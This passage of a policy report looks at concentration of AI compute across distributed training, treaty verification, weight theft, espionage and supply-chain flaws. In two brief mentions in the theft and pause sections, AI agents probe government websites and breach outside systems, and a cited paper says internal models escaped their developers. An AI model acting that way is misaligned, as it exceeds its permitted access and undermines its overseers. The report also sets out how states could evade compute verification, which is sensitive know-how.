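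Google's newest version also removes the need to wait. Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, let a central program merge whatever updates have arrived, so a site that breaks down doesn't stop the others. They simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year. With eight separate groups, the chips spent 88 per cent of their time on useful work, compared with 58 per cent for ordinary training that can continue without its broken machines. (Google's announcement gives 27 per cent for ordinary training, the figure for a system that can't do this.)

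*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second. In a simulation of eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for ordinary training. In Google's tests, the average benchmark score was 64.1 per cent with this method and 64.4 per cent with ordinary training.

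Other results are less favourable. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) describes a trade-off between reducing communication and preserving the quality of the merged model. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) cites research in which going from one site to eight harmed the model as much as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If each further eightfold increase in sites had the same effect, 10,000 participants would need about six times the compute of a single cluster to match its results. Google may have reduced this harm with better merging, or average benchmark scores may be too coarse to show it.

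A small experiment across three supercomputers also produced a worse model. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) reports a perplexity of 34.7 for the three-site model and 28.2 for one trained centrally. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Communication took only 6 per cent of the time when the sites merged their models every 1,000 steps, so the slow links had little to do with the gap.

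A company with a few campuses can probably tolerate the penalty, and it can buy enough fibre to merge more often. But Google's 12-billion-parameter model is about one-eightieth the size of the trillion-parameter example, and public results don't establish how well DiLoCo works at the larger size.

### Strangers over the internet

Ordinary internet connections are too slow for frequent merging. Sending the 2-terabyte update would take three days at 60 megabits per second, which Epoch AI gives as a typical home upload speed. Groups that train over the internet therefore merge their updates rarely, compress them heavily or split the model into small pieces.

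| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | Participants | Reported efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 14 approved groups of eight H100s | 82% of the time spent computing |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Up to 20 at once, at least 70 in all | 94.5% of the time spent computing |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 330 machines, mostly with consumer chips | 63% as many tokens per unit of compute as a central cluster |
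| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 48 single chips in five US data centres | About 65% of the speed of chips in one place |

The percentages measure different things. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports 20 minutes of computing followed by 70 seconds of communication. These times don't account for any loss in what the model learns from each token. *Orion-100B* (Cruz) is an account by the company behind the run. Its 65 per cent seems to cover only the training phases, which took up 82 per cent of the time, so the overall speed was probably closer to 53 per cent.

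Orion-100B has the most parameters of the four, but its developers stopped training it after two days because of the cost. They present the run as a demonstration of the system and don't yet let strangers join. Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, assuming the usual six operations per parameter per token. That is about 700 times as many as Orion-100B and about a thousandth of Grok 4's total.

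Covenant-72B scored higher than Meta's Llama 2 70B on some tests and lower on others. Meta released Llama 2 70B in 2023 and trained it on nearly twice as many tokens. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fully controlled, because the data and training methods differed.

Training runs described as "open to anyone" also differ in the hardware they require and in how much of the model each participant holds. Each participant in Covenant-72B had to supply at least eight Nvidia B200s, which cost about $50 an hour to rent by Cruz's estimate. Each also held the whole model. Pluralis-8B accepted ordinary graphics cards and gave each machine only one part of the model, so no contributor had all the weights.

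In late 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs conducted over the internet was growing about 20-fold a year, against fivefold for the leading models. If both rates continued, the internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts this will happen this decade, because the organisers would struggle to gather enough chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, had enough computing power at its peak to train a model of roughly GPT-4's generation in 100 days. Companies that can afford their own data centres also have little reason to train over the internet, though doing so might one day help someone evade an agreement that covers only large sites.

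### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites because much of the work is generating text. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the training chips adjust the weights to make the better attempts more likely. The machines that write the attempts don't have to exchange anything with each other. They send back text, and an attempt of 10,000 tokens is only tens of kilobytes.

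These machines need new copies of the weights from time to time, but the copies can be out of date, often by two to five steps. If one new copy an hour is enough, a site that generates text for the trillion-parameter model needs a link of about 4.4 gigabits per second. Sending the update after every 10-second step would take 360 times as much bandwidth.

The company Prime Intellect used this approach to train INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters. More than 800 machines took part, and those that generated text used four times as much compute as those that adjusted the weights. At that ratio, only a fifth of the compute needs the fast connections of a single cluster.

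Epoch AI expects much of the compute in future large runs to go to reinforcement learning and generating training data, which would weaken the technical case for a single campus. But the practical advantages of one site remain, and even Prime Intellect ran its larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralised cluster.

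## How few sites and few firms make coordination easier

Governments or firms that agree to limit large training runs need to check that the others comply. They have to find the sites, count the chips, learn what the chips are doing, and be able to stop them. Having few large sites makes the search shorter, having few chip makers makes the chips easier to count, and having few owners and users makes it easier to reach an agreement.

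*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why compute is easier to govern than data, algorithms or skilled people. It is detectable, because large clusters need big buildings and a lot of power. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, whereas a published algorithm is easy to copy and nobody can take it back. It is quantifiable, because chips have known speeds and inspectors can count them. The fourth reason is that only a few firms can supply it.

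### Finding the sites

In November 2025, Epoch AI was tracking 13 large US sites through satellite images and permits. These sites held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100 equivalents delivered by then. A one-gigawatt site is hard to hide because it uses as much electricity as about a million US homes. Observers also have time to notice it, since sites in Epoch's database take between 1 and 3.6 years to reach one gigawatt of total power after construction starts.

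Epoch AI's forecasts from that month give some idea of how much an outsider can learn this way. It expected Colossus 2 to have 1.4 million H100e in 2026, and its estimate for late November 2026 was 1.475 million. It was too optimistic about Meta's Prometheus, which it expected to pass one gigawatt of total power in May. The 676 megawatts of IT power it later estimated for November corresponds to only about 880 megawatts in total. (The later figures are also Epoch AI's own, so this is a weaker test than an independent count would be.)

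Finding a data centre doesn't show what it is used for. Sastry and colleagues point out that most data centres also do work unrelated to AI. Ansari's (2026) review, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that climate simulations or financial modelling can draw power in much the same way as AI training. No published study gives a rate of false alarms for power monitoring.

Smaller sites are a bigger problem for verification because they are harder to detect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers a state that splits 100,000 H100s among 20 secret sites. Each site would need about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 US homes, and could hide among the some 500 data centres worldwide with more than 10 megawatts of capacity. A determined government could afford to split the training run this way even if that made it 30 per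 cent more expensive. The sites would also get harder to find over time, because the amount of work chips do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. After two years, new chips could do the same work on less than 2.5 megawatts per site.

Companies build giant sites today because such sites are cheaper and faster to run, and the companies have little reason to hide them. An agreement that banned large training runs would give anyone planning to cheat a reason to scatter their chips, so detection under a treaty may be harder than the present concentration suggests.

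### Counting the chips

For this reason Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for buildings. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the large majority of the most advanced ones. TSMC depends on a single Dutch supplier, ASML, for the lithography machines that print the circuits. Fewer than 20 factories make cutting-edge AI chips, so inspectors could record each chip there and follow it to the site where it will run.

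At a declared site, the operator would report the number and type of its chips. Inspectors would check a random sample against the register, while cameras and perimeter checks would make it harder to remove chips between visits. A small sample is enough to detect a large shortfall. If 5 per cent of the registered chips are missing, a sample of 60 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). If only 0.5 per cent are missing, the chance falls to 26 per cent.

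Chips could also report their location. A server sends a coded challenge, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be. A reply that arrives within one millisecond must come from within 150 kilometres, because light can travel at most 300 kilometres in that time, there and back. According to Ansari, a software version would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. But anyone who extracts the key can make a different machine answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a capable state, and they expect more secure ones to take at least two years.

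Tracking new chips does not cover those already sold. Companies had bought about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, and the 20 secret sites would need only about 100,000, or 0.5 per cent. A register that covered 99.5 per cent of the world's chips could still miss enough to supply all 20 sites. Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers brought more than 100,000 chips into China in 2024 alone.

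### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know how many chips a site has, they know the most computing it can do. Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting, in which the operator logs every job and inspectors verify enough of the log to show that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

Big sites are easier to find, but a small percentage error in accounting for their chip-hours leaves more room for cheating. Suppose an agreement bans runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. An H100 working at half its peak 8-bit speed would need about 280,000 hours for that. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so inspectors would have to account for more than 96 per cent of them to rule out a banned run. At a site with 100,000 H100s, they would have to account for 99.6 per cent.

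Inspectors could check the log by rerunning part of a job in a data centre that both sides trust. That data centre would need the code, and possibly the weights, which a government might guard as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons. Both sides would also have to be sure that nobody had tampered with the data centre's chips during manufacture. Scher and Thiergart think this could take years of joint work.

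A less intrusive option is to limit how fast data can move between groups of chips. The operator might divide a site into groups of 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links between groups. The slow links could still carry text answers to users, but the updates that chips exchange in ordinary training would take too long. Inspectors could check the cables and network equipment without seeing any code. However, the limit might also block permitted work with images and video, and developers could get around it by using training methods that merge updates only rarely. It would probably be less effective against reinforcement learning, much of which can run over slow links.

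Power use and network traffic can also help show whether a data centre is training AI. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy in cooperative cloud data centres, but nobody has systematically tested them against operators who try to disguise their work. Scher and Thiergart note that a state could make training look like inference if it accepted a 20 per cent slowdown. They suggest giving inspectors temporary access to the code of an approved job, so the inspectors can record its normal power pattern and later look for departures from it.

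A meter inside each chip would be more direct. Ansari cites an estimate that such meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely, or five and a half to eight years in all. By then China may make competitive chips without TSMC or ASML, and the few firms that could now require the meters may no longer control the chip supply. Ansari therefore finds that the tools a treaty would need most are the furthest from ready. Physical inspections, power monitoring, cloud billing records and export controls are available now.

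Until the missing technology is available, inspectors can compensate with more access, for instance by reading the code themselves. Concentration makes such access more practical because inspectors have fewer sites to staff and protect, though every inspector with that much access is also a possible source of leaks.

### Stopping a training run

Whoever controls a site can disconnect its chips from the network or the power supply. Cloud companies already suspend customers' accounts for other reasons, so a regulator could ask them to suspend a customer that breaks a limit on training. Five owners hold 71 per cent of AI compute, so the regulator would have few companies to ask. But a customer can move to a provider in another country, and a developer that owns its chips, such as SpaceXAI, has no cloud provider that could cut it off.

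Stopping chips in another country is much harder. Some researchers propose chips that need a regularly renewed licence. In one design, the chip drops to 1 per cent of normal performance when the licence runs out. Ansari says these off-switches need further research, and expects many governments to object because the few countries that make the chips would control them. Requiring a majority of governments to approve each use might reduce that objection, but nobody has worked out such a system in detail.

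Controlling chips limits training far more effectively than it limits the use of finished models. Running one copy of a model takes few chips, so Sastry and colleagues doubt that regulators could find every machine running it. Once a developer has published the weights, closing its largest site won't remove copies held elsewhere.

### A draft treaty that would gather the chips

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) combine these steps in a draft treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research organisation, and believe AI much more capable than people could cause human extinction. They want to stop progress towards it, possibly for decades, while allowing people to keep using today's models.

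The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from on-site US and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs would need no permission. Further training of an existing model would be capped at 10²³. The 10²⁴ limit is strict even by past standards, since training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations and between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit by mid-2025. Volunteers trained Covenant-72B over the internet using about half the limit, so that run would have needed approval.

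Under the proposed treaty, each country would have to place every cluster of more than 16 H100 equivalents in a declared facility within 120 days. Inspectors should be able to reach each facility within 12 hours of landing at an international airport. Large data centres could stay where they are, and owners of smaller clusters could move their chips there and use the chips remotely. If a country had too many facilities to monitor, the treaty's technical body could tell it to merge them. The treaty would therefore concentrate compute in fewer sites without changing who owns or uses it.

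Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect almost no hobbyists. The sixteen chips would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, again assuming they run at half their peak 8-bit speed. The table applies the same assumption to larger clusters and gives Scher and colleagues' view of how easily governments could find them.

| Cluster (H100s) | Ease of finding it | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
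|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days |
| 100 | Quite difficult below this size | 4 months |
| 16 | Largest cluster allowed outside declared facilities | 2 years |

The larger clusters would take somewhat longer than the times given, because communication between chips and breakdowns slow them down. Even so, a cluster of 100 chips could exceed the main limit in a few months and might escape detection. Scher and colleagues accept that the 16-chip rule would be hard to enforce, and they rely partly on whistleblowers, interviews and surprise inspections.

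A cheat could also link many permitted clusters. The draft counts chips in different places as one cluster if more than 25 gigabits per second can pass between them, but Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. A second clause would make such a run illegal because it covers any chips that work on a job together, whatever their connection, but inspectors would still have to discover the run. The draft also limits an undeclared cluster's memory to 1,280 gigabytes. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up 2,000 gigabytes at two bytes each, so cheats would have to train a smaller model or split the large one across clusters, which is slower.

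Better training methods would weaken all of these limits. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of performance falls threefold each year. To keep the same control over capabilities, the 16-chip threshold would have to drop to about five chips after one year and fewer than two after two years. They would therefore also ban some AI research, which they concede is normally a bad idea. They also acknowledge that inspections could expose secrets, that the United States would give up its technological lead, and that governments could abuse the new powers. At the time of writing, they saw no political will for the full agreement.

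### Why the number of parties matters

An agreement among n parties has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that may want to check on each other. Five parties form 10 pairs, and 20 parties form 190. A shared inspectorate reduces this difference because each party can deal with one central body, but the parties still have to agree on its powers and trust its findings.

The chance that everyone complies also falls as more parties join. If each party independently has a 95 per cent chance of keeping its promise, the chance that all of them do is 77 per cent for five parties and 36 per cent for 20. Real parties don't act independently, since one firm's defection can push others to follow.

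MIRI's draft is designed to keep the number of decision-makers low. Membership is meant to be worldwide, but the executive council begins with only the United States and China. Both must agree to any new policy, which has the drawback that either can block it.

An agreement among a small group also loses more coverage when one member stays out. OpenAI had about 28 per cent of the compute used by the five largest developers at the end of 2025, so an agreement among the other four would have left out that share.

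### Commitments and pauses in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, and the company committed to letting outside evaluators work inside it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same, according to the news agency ANI. With so few leading developers, one company's offer could bring a public answer from its main competitor almost at once. Evaluators inside a company can also see what its chips are being used for, which satellite images can't show.

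The White House accord of 29 September had more signatories. NDTV Profit named Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now SpaceXAI), and reported that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable. It covers internal controls and outside auditors. The accord includes the leading US users of compute much more fully than the owners. All five developers in Epoch AI's estimates of compute use signed, but Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, which own about 36 per cent of the world's AI compute, did not. No Chinese company signed either.

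The firms that paused did so separately. OpenAI halted some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run, which it restarted on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In late September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had stopped training its latest models after its agents probed government websites. Within a week, Google announced a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon.

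These cases are evidence that a company can stop its own work quickly when it sees a danger. They are much weaker evidence that companies can restrain each other, because none of the pauses depended on a competitor pausing too. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested in September that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, even though Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns.

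### How long the leaders can wait

A pause among the leaders can preserve their lead only until someone outside the pause catches up. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody else did, they thought the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. Both estimates are rough, and they cover only the time needed to match the leaders' current models, which may still be far from the superintelligence that the treaty is meant to prevent.

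A few months can be enough time to fix a known security flaw or test a model more thoroughly, but not to develop and deploy meters inside the world's chips, even on the fastest estimate. Leaders who want a longer pause would have to bring in their followers or limit the followers' access to chips, which makes the agreement larger and harder to check.

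## How concentration changes the risk of theft and espionage

When there are only a few leading developers, an agreement is easier to reach, but spy agencies also know where to look. Whether concentration makes theft more likely depends on how the thief gets in. Fewer sites mean fewer entrances to guard and usually fewer copies of the model weights. Concentration in fewer firms also leaves fewer networks and staffs to infiltrate, but a thief who gets into one can steal more.

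### Routes to weights and secrets

RAND lists 38 methods of stealing model weights, in nine categories, and judges eight of them feasible only for leading state agencies. Attackers have already used the vast majority of the 38, though not necessarily against an AI company. A real operation often combines several methods, such as using a stolen password to enter the network and then a software flaw to reach the weights.

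Fifteen of the 38 attacks are ordinary computer break-ins. An attacker exploits a software flaw, steals a password, defeats the access controls or finds a copy that someone forgot to protect. Closing sites does little against most of these, because a company may manage all its sites through the same accounts, and the break-in can start on an office laptop. Having fewer sites helps mainly by reducing the number of copies.

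Having fewer developers leaves fewer networks to break into, but having fewer data centre owners can make a single break-in much worse. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report from the company Gladstone AI, mentions Chinese state-backed hackers who obtained a cryptographic key from Microsoft that gave them full access to encrypted data on cloud servers. If several developers rent from the same owner, a key like that could expose them all. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that AI agents also breached outside systems in 2026.

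#### Insiders

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about many methods but generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk. A thief can bribe or blackmail an employee, or get an accomplice hired. Harris and Harris add that Chinese agencies pressure researchers through their relatives in China.

The risk of insider theft depends on how many people have access. Suppose a team has 200 employees with access, and each has a one-in-2,000 chance of helping a thief in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is just under 10 per cent (1 − 0.9995²⁰⁰). Across four such teams, it is 33 per cent. Merging the four teams into one project lowers that chance only if fewer people have access. If all 800 keep their access, each might also know what all four teams know.

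Fewer sites would mean fewer technicians near the machines, but this would do little to protect algorithmic secrets, which employees can pass on in conversation. Researchers told Harris and Harris that some individual insights could let a rival train models ten times more efficiently.

#### Suppliers

An attacker can tamper with equipment before delivery, hide malicious code in software the developer uses, or steal information from a vendor. Having fewer sites makes little difference to these risks if one factory supplies all of them. Having fewer firms could help, since a very large customer can insist on inspecting a supplier's work. But a very large order may reveal which parts are going to a valuable site.

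Harris and Harris doubt that inspection would be enough against a state that controls much of the supply chain. A former intelligence official told them that the only guaranteed defence was to control every component from the mine to installation. No AI company comes close to that level of control, however many sites it has.

#### Physical access

Physical attacks range from planting a small device to an armed break-in or a military takeover. Some cost little, such as using a $180 USB cable that RAND says can give an attacker full remote control of a device. Having fewer sites lowers this risk, because the owner has fewer entrances to watch and can spend more on each.

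The risk also depends on which country holds the weights. RAND mostly assumes that a foreign state is trying to steal them secretly, but a government that uses its police or army against a company on its own soil is much harder to stop. A developer that keeps every copy in one country therefore depends heavily on that country's government, but spreading copies over ten countries would mean trusting ten governments.

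#### Emissions from equipment

Working computers give off electromagnetic signals, sound and vibration, and their power use varies with the calculation. Spies can sometimes reconstruct information from these traces, a method called a side-channel attack. Harris and Harris saw a demonstration in which attackers worked out the architecture, or design, of a small AI model from its power use alone. Knowing a model's architecture gives an attacker far less than having its weights.

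RAND's experts disagreed widely about how feasible such attacks are. One common view is that emissions carry too little data to reveal the weights but could reveal the key that decrypts them. If an emission leaked one megabit per second, copying the 2 terabytes of weights in a trillion-parameter model would take about six months, but copying a 256-bit key would take less than a millisecond. Harris and Harris think some states may be able to copy weights directly under certain conditions, but they redacted details from that passage, so readers can't fully assess the claim.

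An eavesdropper usually has to get close to the equipment, so fewer sites mean fewer places to try. Training at a single site also needs no long-distance links, and former cyber operators told Harris and Harris that even private fibre between data centres is highly vulnerable to established state methods. The number of firms matters less for eavesdropping than where they put their machines.

### One holder or four

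Suppose four cloud companies hold copies of the same weights, and each has a 10 per cent chance of having them stolen in a given period. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 per cent. A single holder would be safer than the four together as long as its own risk was below 34 per cent, even if that was three times as high as each of theirs.

The threshold falls when the four companies share a weakness. In the extreme case, one software flaw accounts for each company's entire 10 per cent risk, and a thief who can use it robs all four. The chance that at least one loses the weights is then also 10 per cent, so a single holder is safer only if its own risk is below 10 per cent. In an intermediate case, the shared flaw carries a 5 per cent chance of theft, and independent weaknesses bring each company's total to 10 per cent. The threshold is then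 about 24 per cent.

These figures assume that all four hold the same model. Four competing developers each have their own, so the result depends on what the thief wants. If any leading model will do, the thief's chance is 34 per cent. If only the best one is worth stealing and only one developer has it, the chance is 10 per cent, and a merged developer would need a risk below 10 per cent to improve on that. (The wider argument over merging developers also involves speed, competition and political control.)

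#### What the attacker spends

A single holder's risk won't stay at 10 per cent if the richer prize attracts more effort. A simple formula for such contests sets the chance of theft at

p = A / (A + D)

where A is what the attacker spends and D is what the holder spends on defence. In the example with four holders, let the attacker spend 1 unit on each and let each holder spend 9 on defence. The chance of theft from each is 1/(1 + 9), or 10 per cent.

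The table gives the chance of theft at different levels of defence spending if one holder has all the weights. A budget of 9 is what each of the four holders spent before, and 36 is their combined total.

| Attacker's spending | Defence of 9 | Defence of 18 | Defence of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 31% | 18% | 10% |
| 8 | 47% | 31% | 18% |
| 16 | 64% | 47% | 31% |

An attacker who directs the same 4 units at the single holder succeeds 31 per cent of the time against a defence of 9, slightly less often than against the four. If the richer prize attracts 8 units, the risk rises to 47 per cent and the four separate holders are safer. If the single holder has the combined defence budget of 36, the attacker would have to spend about 19 units, nearly five times the original total, to bring the risk back up to 34 per cent.

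In general, the single holder does better than four independent ones when it spends more than about 1.9 times as much as the attacker. If the four share all their risk, the threshold is 10 per cent, and the single holder has to spend more than nine times as much as the attacker to do better.

Using the same software can also make each of the four holders cheaper to attack. According to RAND, states build reusable tools, so each further attack costs much less than the first. If the attacker spends all 4 units on one tool that works against all four holders, the risk to each rises from 10 to 31 per cent. Each is then no safer than a single holder with a defence of 9, and much less safe than a single holder with the combined budget of all four.

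The formula is only an illustration, and it understates how hard defence is to buy. A security expert who works with leading AI developers told Harris and Harris that reaching SL4, the level meant to resist most standard operations by leading states, would take at least 18 months to two years and a "massive investment". A new central holder could therefore attract attacks well before its defences improve. RAND's list of serious breaches also suggests that a large budget alone is not enough, since it includes several US intelligence agencies as well as Google and Microsoft.

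Attackers also have limited capacity. RAND thought a leading cyber power could mount only a handful of top-priority operations a year. The choice of target is easy if the most valuable weights are in one place, but if four developers hold weights of similar value, a state may have to choose among them or give each less attention.

### Shared chips, drivers and cloud tools

Competing companies still buy many of the same products. A flaw in one of those products can expose every company that uses it, so a market with many sites and owners may have far fewer independent defences than it seems to.

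Nvidia disclosed such a flaw in its Container Toolkit in July 2025. Cloud companies often run customers' programs in containers, software packages that keep one customer's work apart from another's on the same machine, and the toolkit lets those programs use Nvidia chips. According to GCVE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), a public database entry that reproduces Nvidia's advisory, the flaw could let an attacker run any code with elevated permissions, and so read data, alter it or stop the service. It affected every version of the toolkit up to 1.17.7, and Nvidia rated its severity 9.0 out of 10.

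A flaw in an NVIDIA AI toolkit could have let a malicious customer escape from a container and take over the whole machine. SecurityWeek reported that this might have exposed the AI models of every other customer using the same hardware. Wiz, a security company whose researchers published details of the flaw, estimated that it affected 37 per cent of cloud environments, according to TechRepublic's *Critical Flaw in NVIDIA AI Toolkit Puts Cloud Services at Risk*. That is a vendor's estimate, and it doesn't measure the share of AI compute that was open to attack. The danger was greatest where unrelated customers shared machines, so a developer that rented whole machines was probably less exposed.

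As of 18 July 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had recorded no exploitation of the flaw. Nvidia had published the flaw only a day earlier, so this is weak evidence about what attackers did later. Nvidia had already fixed another flaw in the same tool that February. UCSF's *Vulnerability in Nvidia NVIDIA Container Toolkit* (2025), a notice to the university's staff, warned that the earlier flaw could also let an attacker break out of a container and take over the machine.

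A common supplier makes repairs simpler. Once Nvidia had written a fix, every operator could install it. If operators had used ten different tools, ten teams would have had to look for flaws and repair them. But operators that updated slowly stayed exposed, and by then potential attackers had a published description of the flaw.

The supply of a hardware component can be more concentrated than the ownership of AI compute. Harris and Harris report that ASPEED, a Taiwanese company, makes 70 per cent of the small extra processors that can restart a server or replace its firmware, and that every Nvidia DGX server contains one. ASPEED's share contributes 4,900 points (70²) to the Herfindahl–Hirschman index for these chips, compared with about 1,150 for the five largest owners of AI compute together.

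Operators can't always fix hardware flaws with a quick update, and changing suppliers takes much longer. Harris and Harris expect it to take years to move production of critical components to the United States or its allies. Other chip makers have had problems too. In July 2025, AMD reported four processor flaws that could let attackers infer information from how long operations take (Lee, 2025, *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence*).

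No developer can fix all of this alone. ARI (2026), a paper from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, therefore argues for protecting the AI sector as a whole by sharing more information and formally designating the sector as critical infrastructure. Sharing warnings would be most useful against flaws that several companies have in common, because a company that is attacked can alert the others before the attacker reaches them.

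### Shared buildings and foreign equipment

In a colocation data centre, several companies rent racks in the same building and share its power, cooling and network connections. Shah and Feldman (2026) write in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, an article for the national-security publication Lawfare, that colocation accounts for more than 90 per cent of public data centres and roughly a fifth of the world's computing capacity. An American developer's machines could be inches from those of a Chinese company that has to obey Beijing's intelligence laws.

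Shah and Feldman worry mainly about people with legitimate access. Local contractors replace servers constantly, often on short assignments, and a technician or tenant could plant a device or swap a part. Shared software and cooling controls can also give one tenant a way into another's systems. Shah and Feldman don't identify an AI developer that lost model weights in these ways, so their argument is about opportunity and motive.

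A few large campuses are easier to protect against this route. A developer that fills a whole building has no neighbours, and the building's owner can vet everyone who enters. A developer that spreads its work over many rented rooms may not know who the other tenants are, because landlords rarely advertise it. Shah and Feldman see the greatest risk overseas, especially in Southeast Asia, where American and Chinese companies are competing for scarce space.

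A site with a single owner can still have several tenants, though. OpenAI and Microsoft's own teams share the linked Fairwater sites, and an ordinary cloud region has many more customers. In these cases, concentration means the owner no longer shares another landlord's building with other tenants, but many customers can still share the same network.

The US government considered several rules on these risks. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies verify the identity of customers who train AI on their servers. A January 2025 rule restricted where companies could store model weights and would have required them to keep the weights on separate servers from other companies' data. Shah and Feldman describe both efforts as effectively dead. Commerce also drafted limits on the sale of Chinese equipment to US data centres, but the Trump administration shelved them in early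 2026 to avoid antagonising Beijing. The limits would have covered sites of every size, including a single-owner campus with no foreign tenants.

### Documented cases and unverified claims

Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 people, including AI researchers, intelligence officers and data-centre builders, and visited a working site with former special forces operators. They conclude that China has "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading US developers. They don't name most of their witnesses, and they redacted parts of the report. Their evidence ranges from cases with public documentation to one person's recollection:

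| Case or claim in Harris and Harris | What the thief obtained | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Former Google engineer supplied Chinese firms | AI trade secrets | Justice Department document |
| Hackers obtained a Microsoft key | Access to data on cloud servers | Press report |
| States regularly stole leading models | Weights | Unnamed employees of AI developers |
| Unpublished Google research reached students in China | Research secrets | One former senior intelligence official |
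| Two flaws at OpenAI together allowed theft of its best model | No theft alleged | One former OpenAI researcher |

The first two rows are easier to check than the others because they rest on public material. The Google engineer's case involves secrets, and the Microsoft break-in involves data on cloud servers. Neither is evidence that a state stole a leading model's weights. The claim of regular weight theft would be the most serious in the report if true, but it includes no details of the model, date or thief. The former OpenAI researcher described flaws that created an opportunity for theft. He said managers left them open for months, and he didn't know whether anyone had fixed them since.

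Later accounts can make this evidence look stronger than it is. OECD's *US AI Datacenters Face Chinese Espionage and Sabotage Risks* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, treats Harris and Harris's report as documentation of actual thefts of AI intellectual property. The entry relies on press coverage of the report, so it doesn't independently confirm the claims. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* also recounts the report's findings, and calls it "hawkish in tone".

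RAND had counted one or two leaks of leading models by 2024, and these are better established. But a leak can happen without a spy, so these cases are poor evidence of how often states steal weights.

Public cases are also likely to understate the total. RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced attackers go undiscovered for years. Many national-security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public. This secrecy makes it impossible to calculate a reliable rate of theft, so the 10 per cent in the example with four holders is an assumption.

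The better-documented cases have more to do with firms than with sites. Neither the engineer's access to Google's secrets nor the theft of the Microsoft key required breaking into a huge campus, so moving the same chips into fewer buildings would have done little to prevent either.

### Copying a model through its public service

A competitor can copy part of what a model does without stealing its weights. In distillation, the competitor sends the model many questions and trains another model on the answers. RAND includes distillation among its 38 methods, but it requires only access to the service, which any paying customer may have.

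In July 2026 senior US officials accused Chinese companies of distilling Claude and ChatGPT, which they called "stealing". The accusations followed the release of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* cautions that nobody outside Moonshot knows how much of Kimi's ability came from distillation and how much from its developers' own work.

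The number of sites has almost no effect on the risk that someone copies a model by collecting its answers, because the model gives the same answers from one campus as from twenty. The number of companies that sell access may matter more. If a developer's model is also available through several cloud companies, a copier can divide its questions among them, so each company sees only part of the pattern.

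Distillation also requires chips, because the copier has to train a model on the answers. A White House official, Michael Kratsios, said that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia chips that it either smuggled into China or used remotely in Thailand. Guards around a developer's own data centres can't prevent copiers from getting chips elsewhere, but companies that rent out chips can check who their customers are.

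## How concentration changes the risk of sabotage and physical attack

Spreading compute over more sites gives a thief more places to steal the model weights, but a saboteur would have to stop every site to halt all of a company's computing. This makes a total loss much less likely, though it doesn't reduce the average loss.

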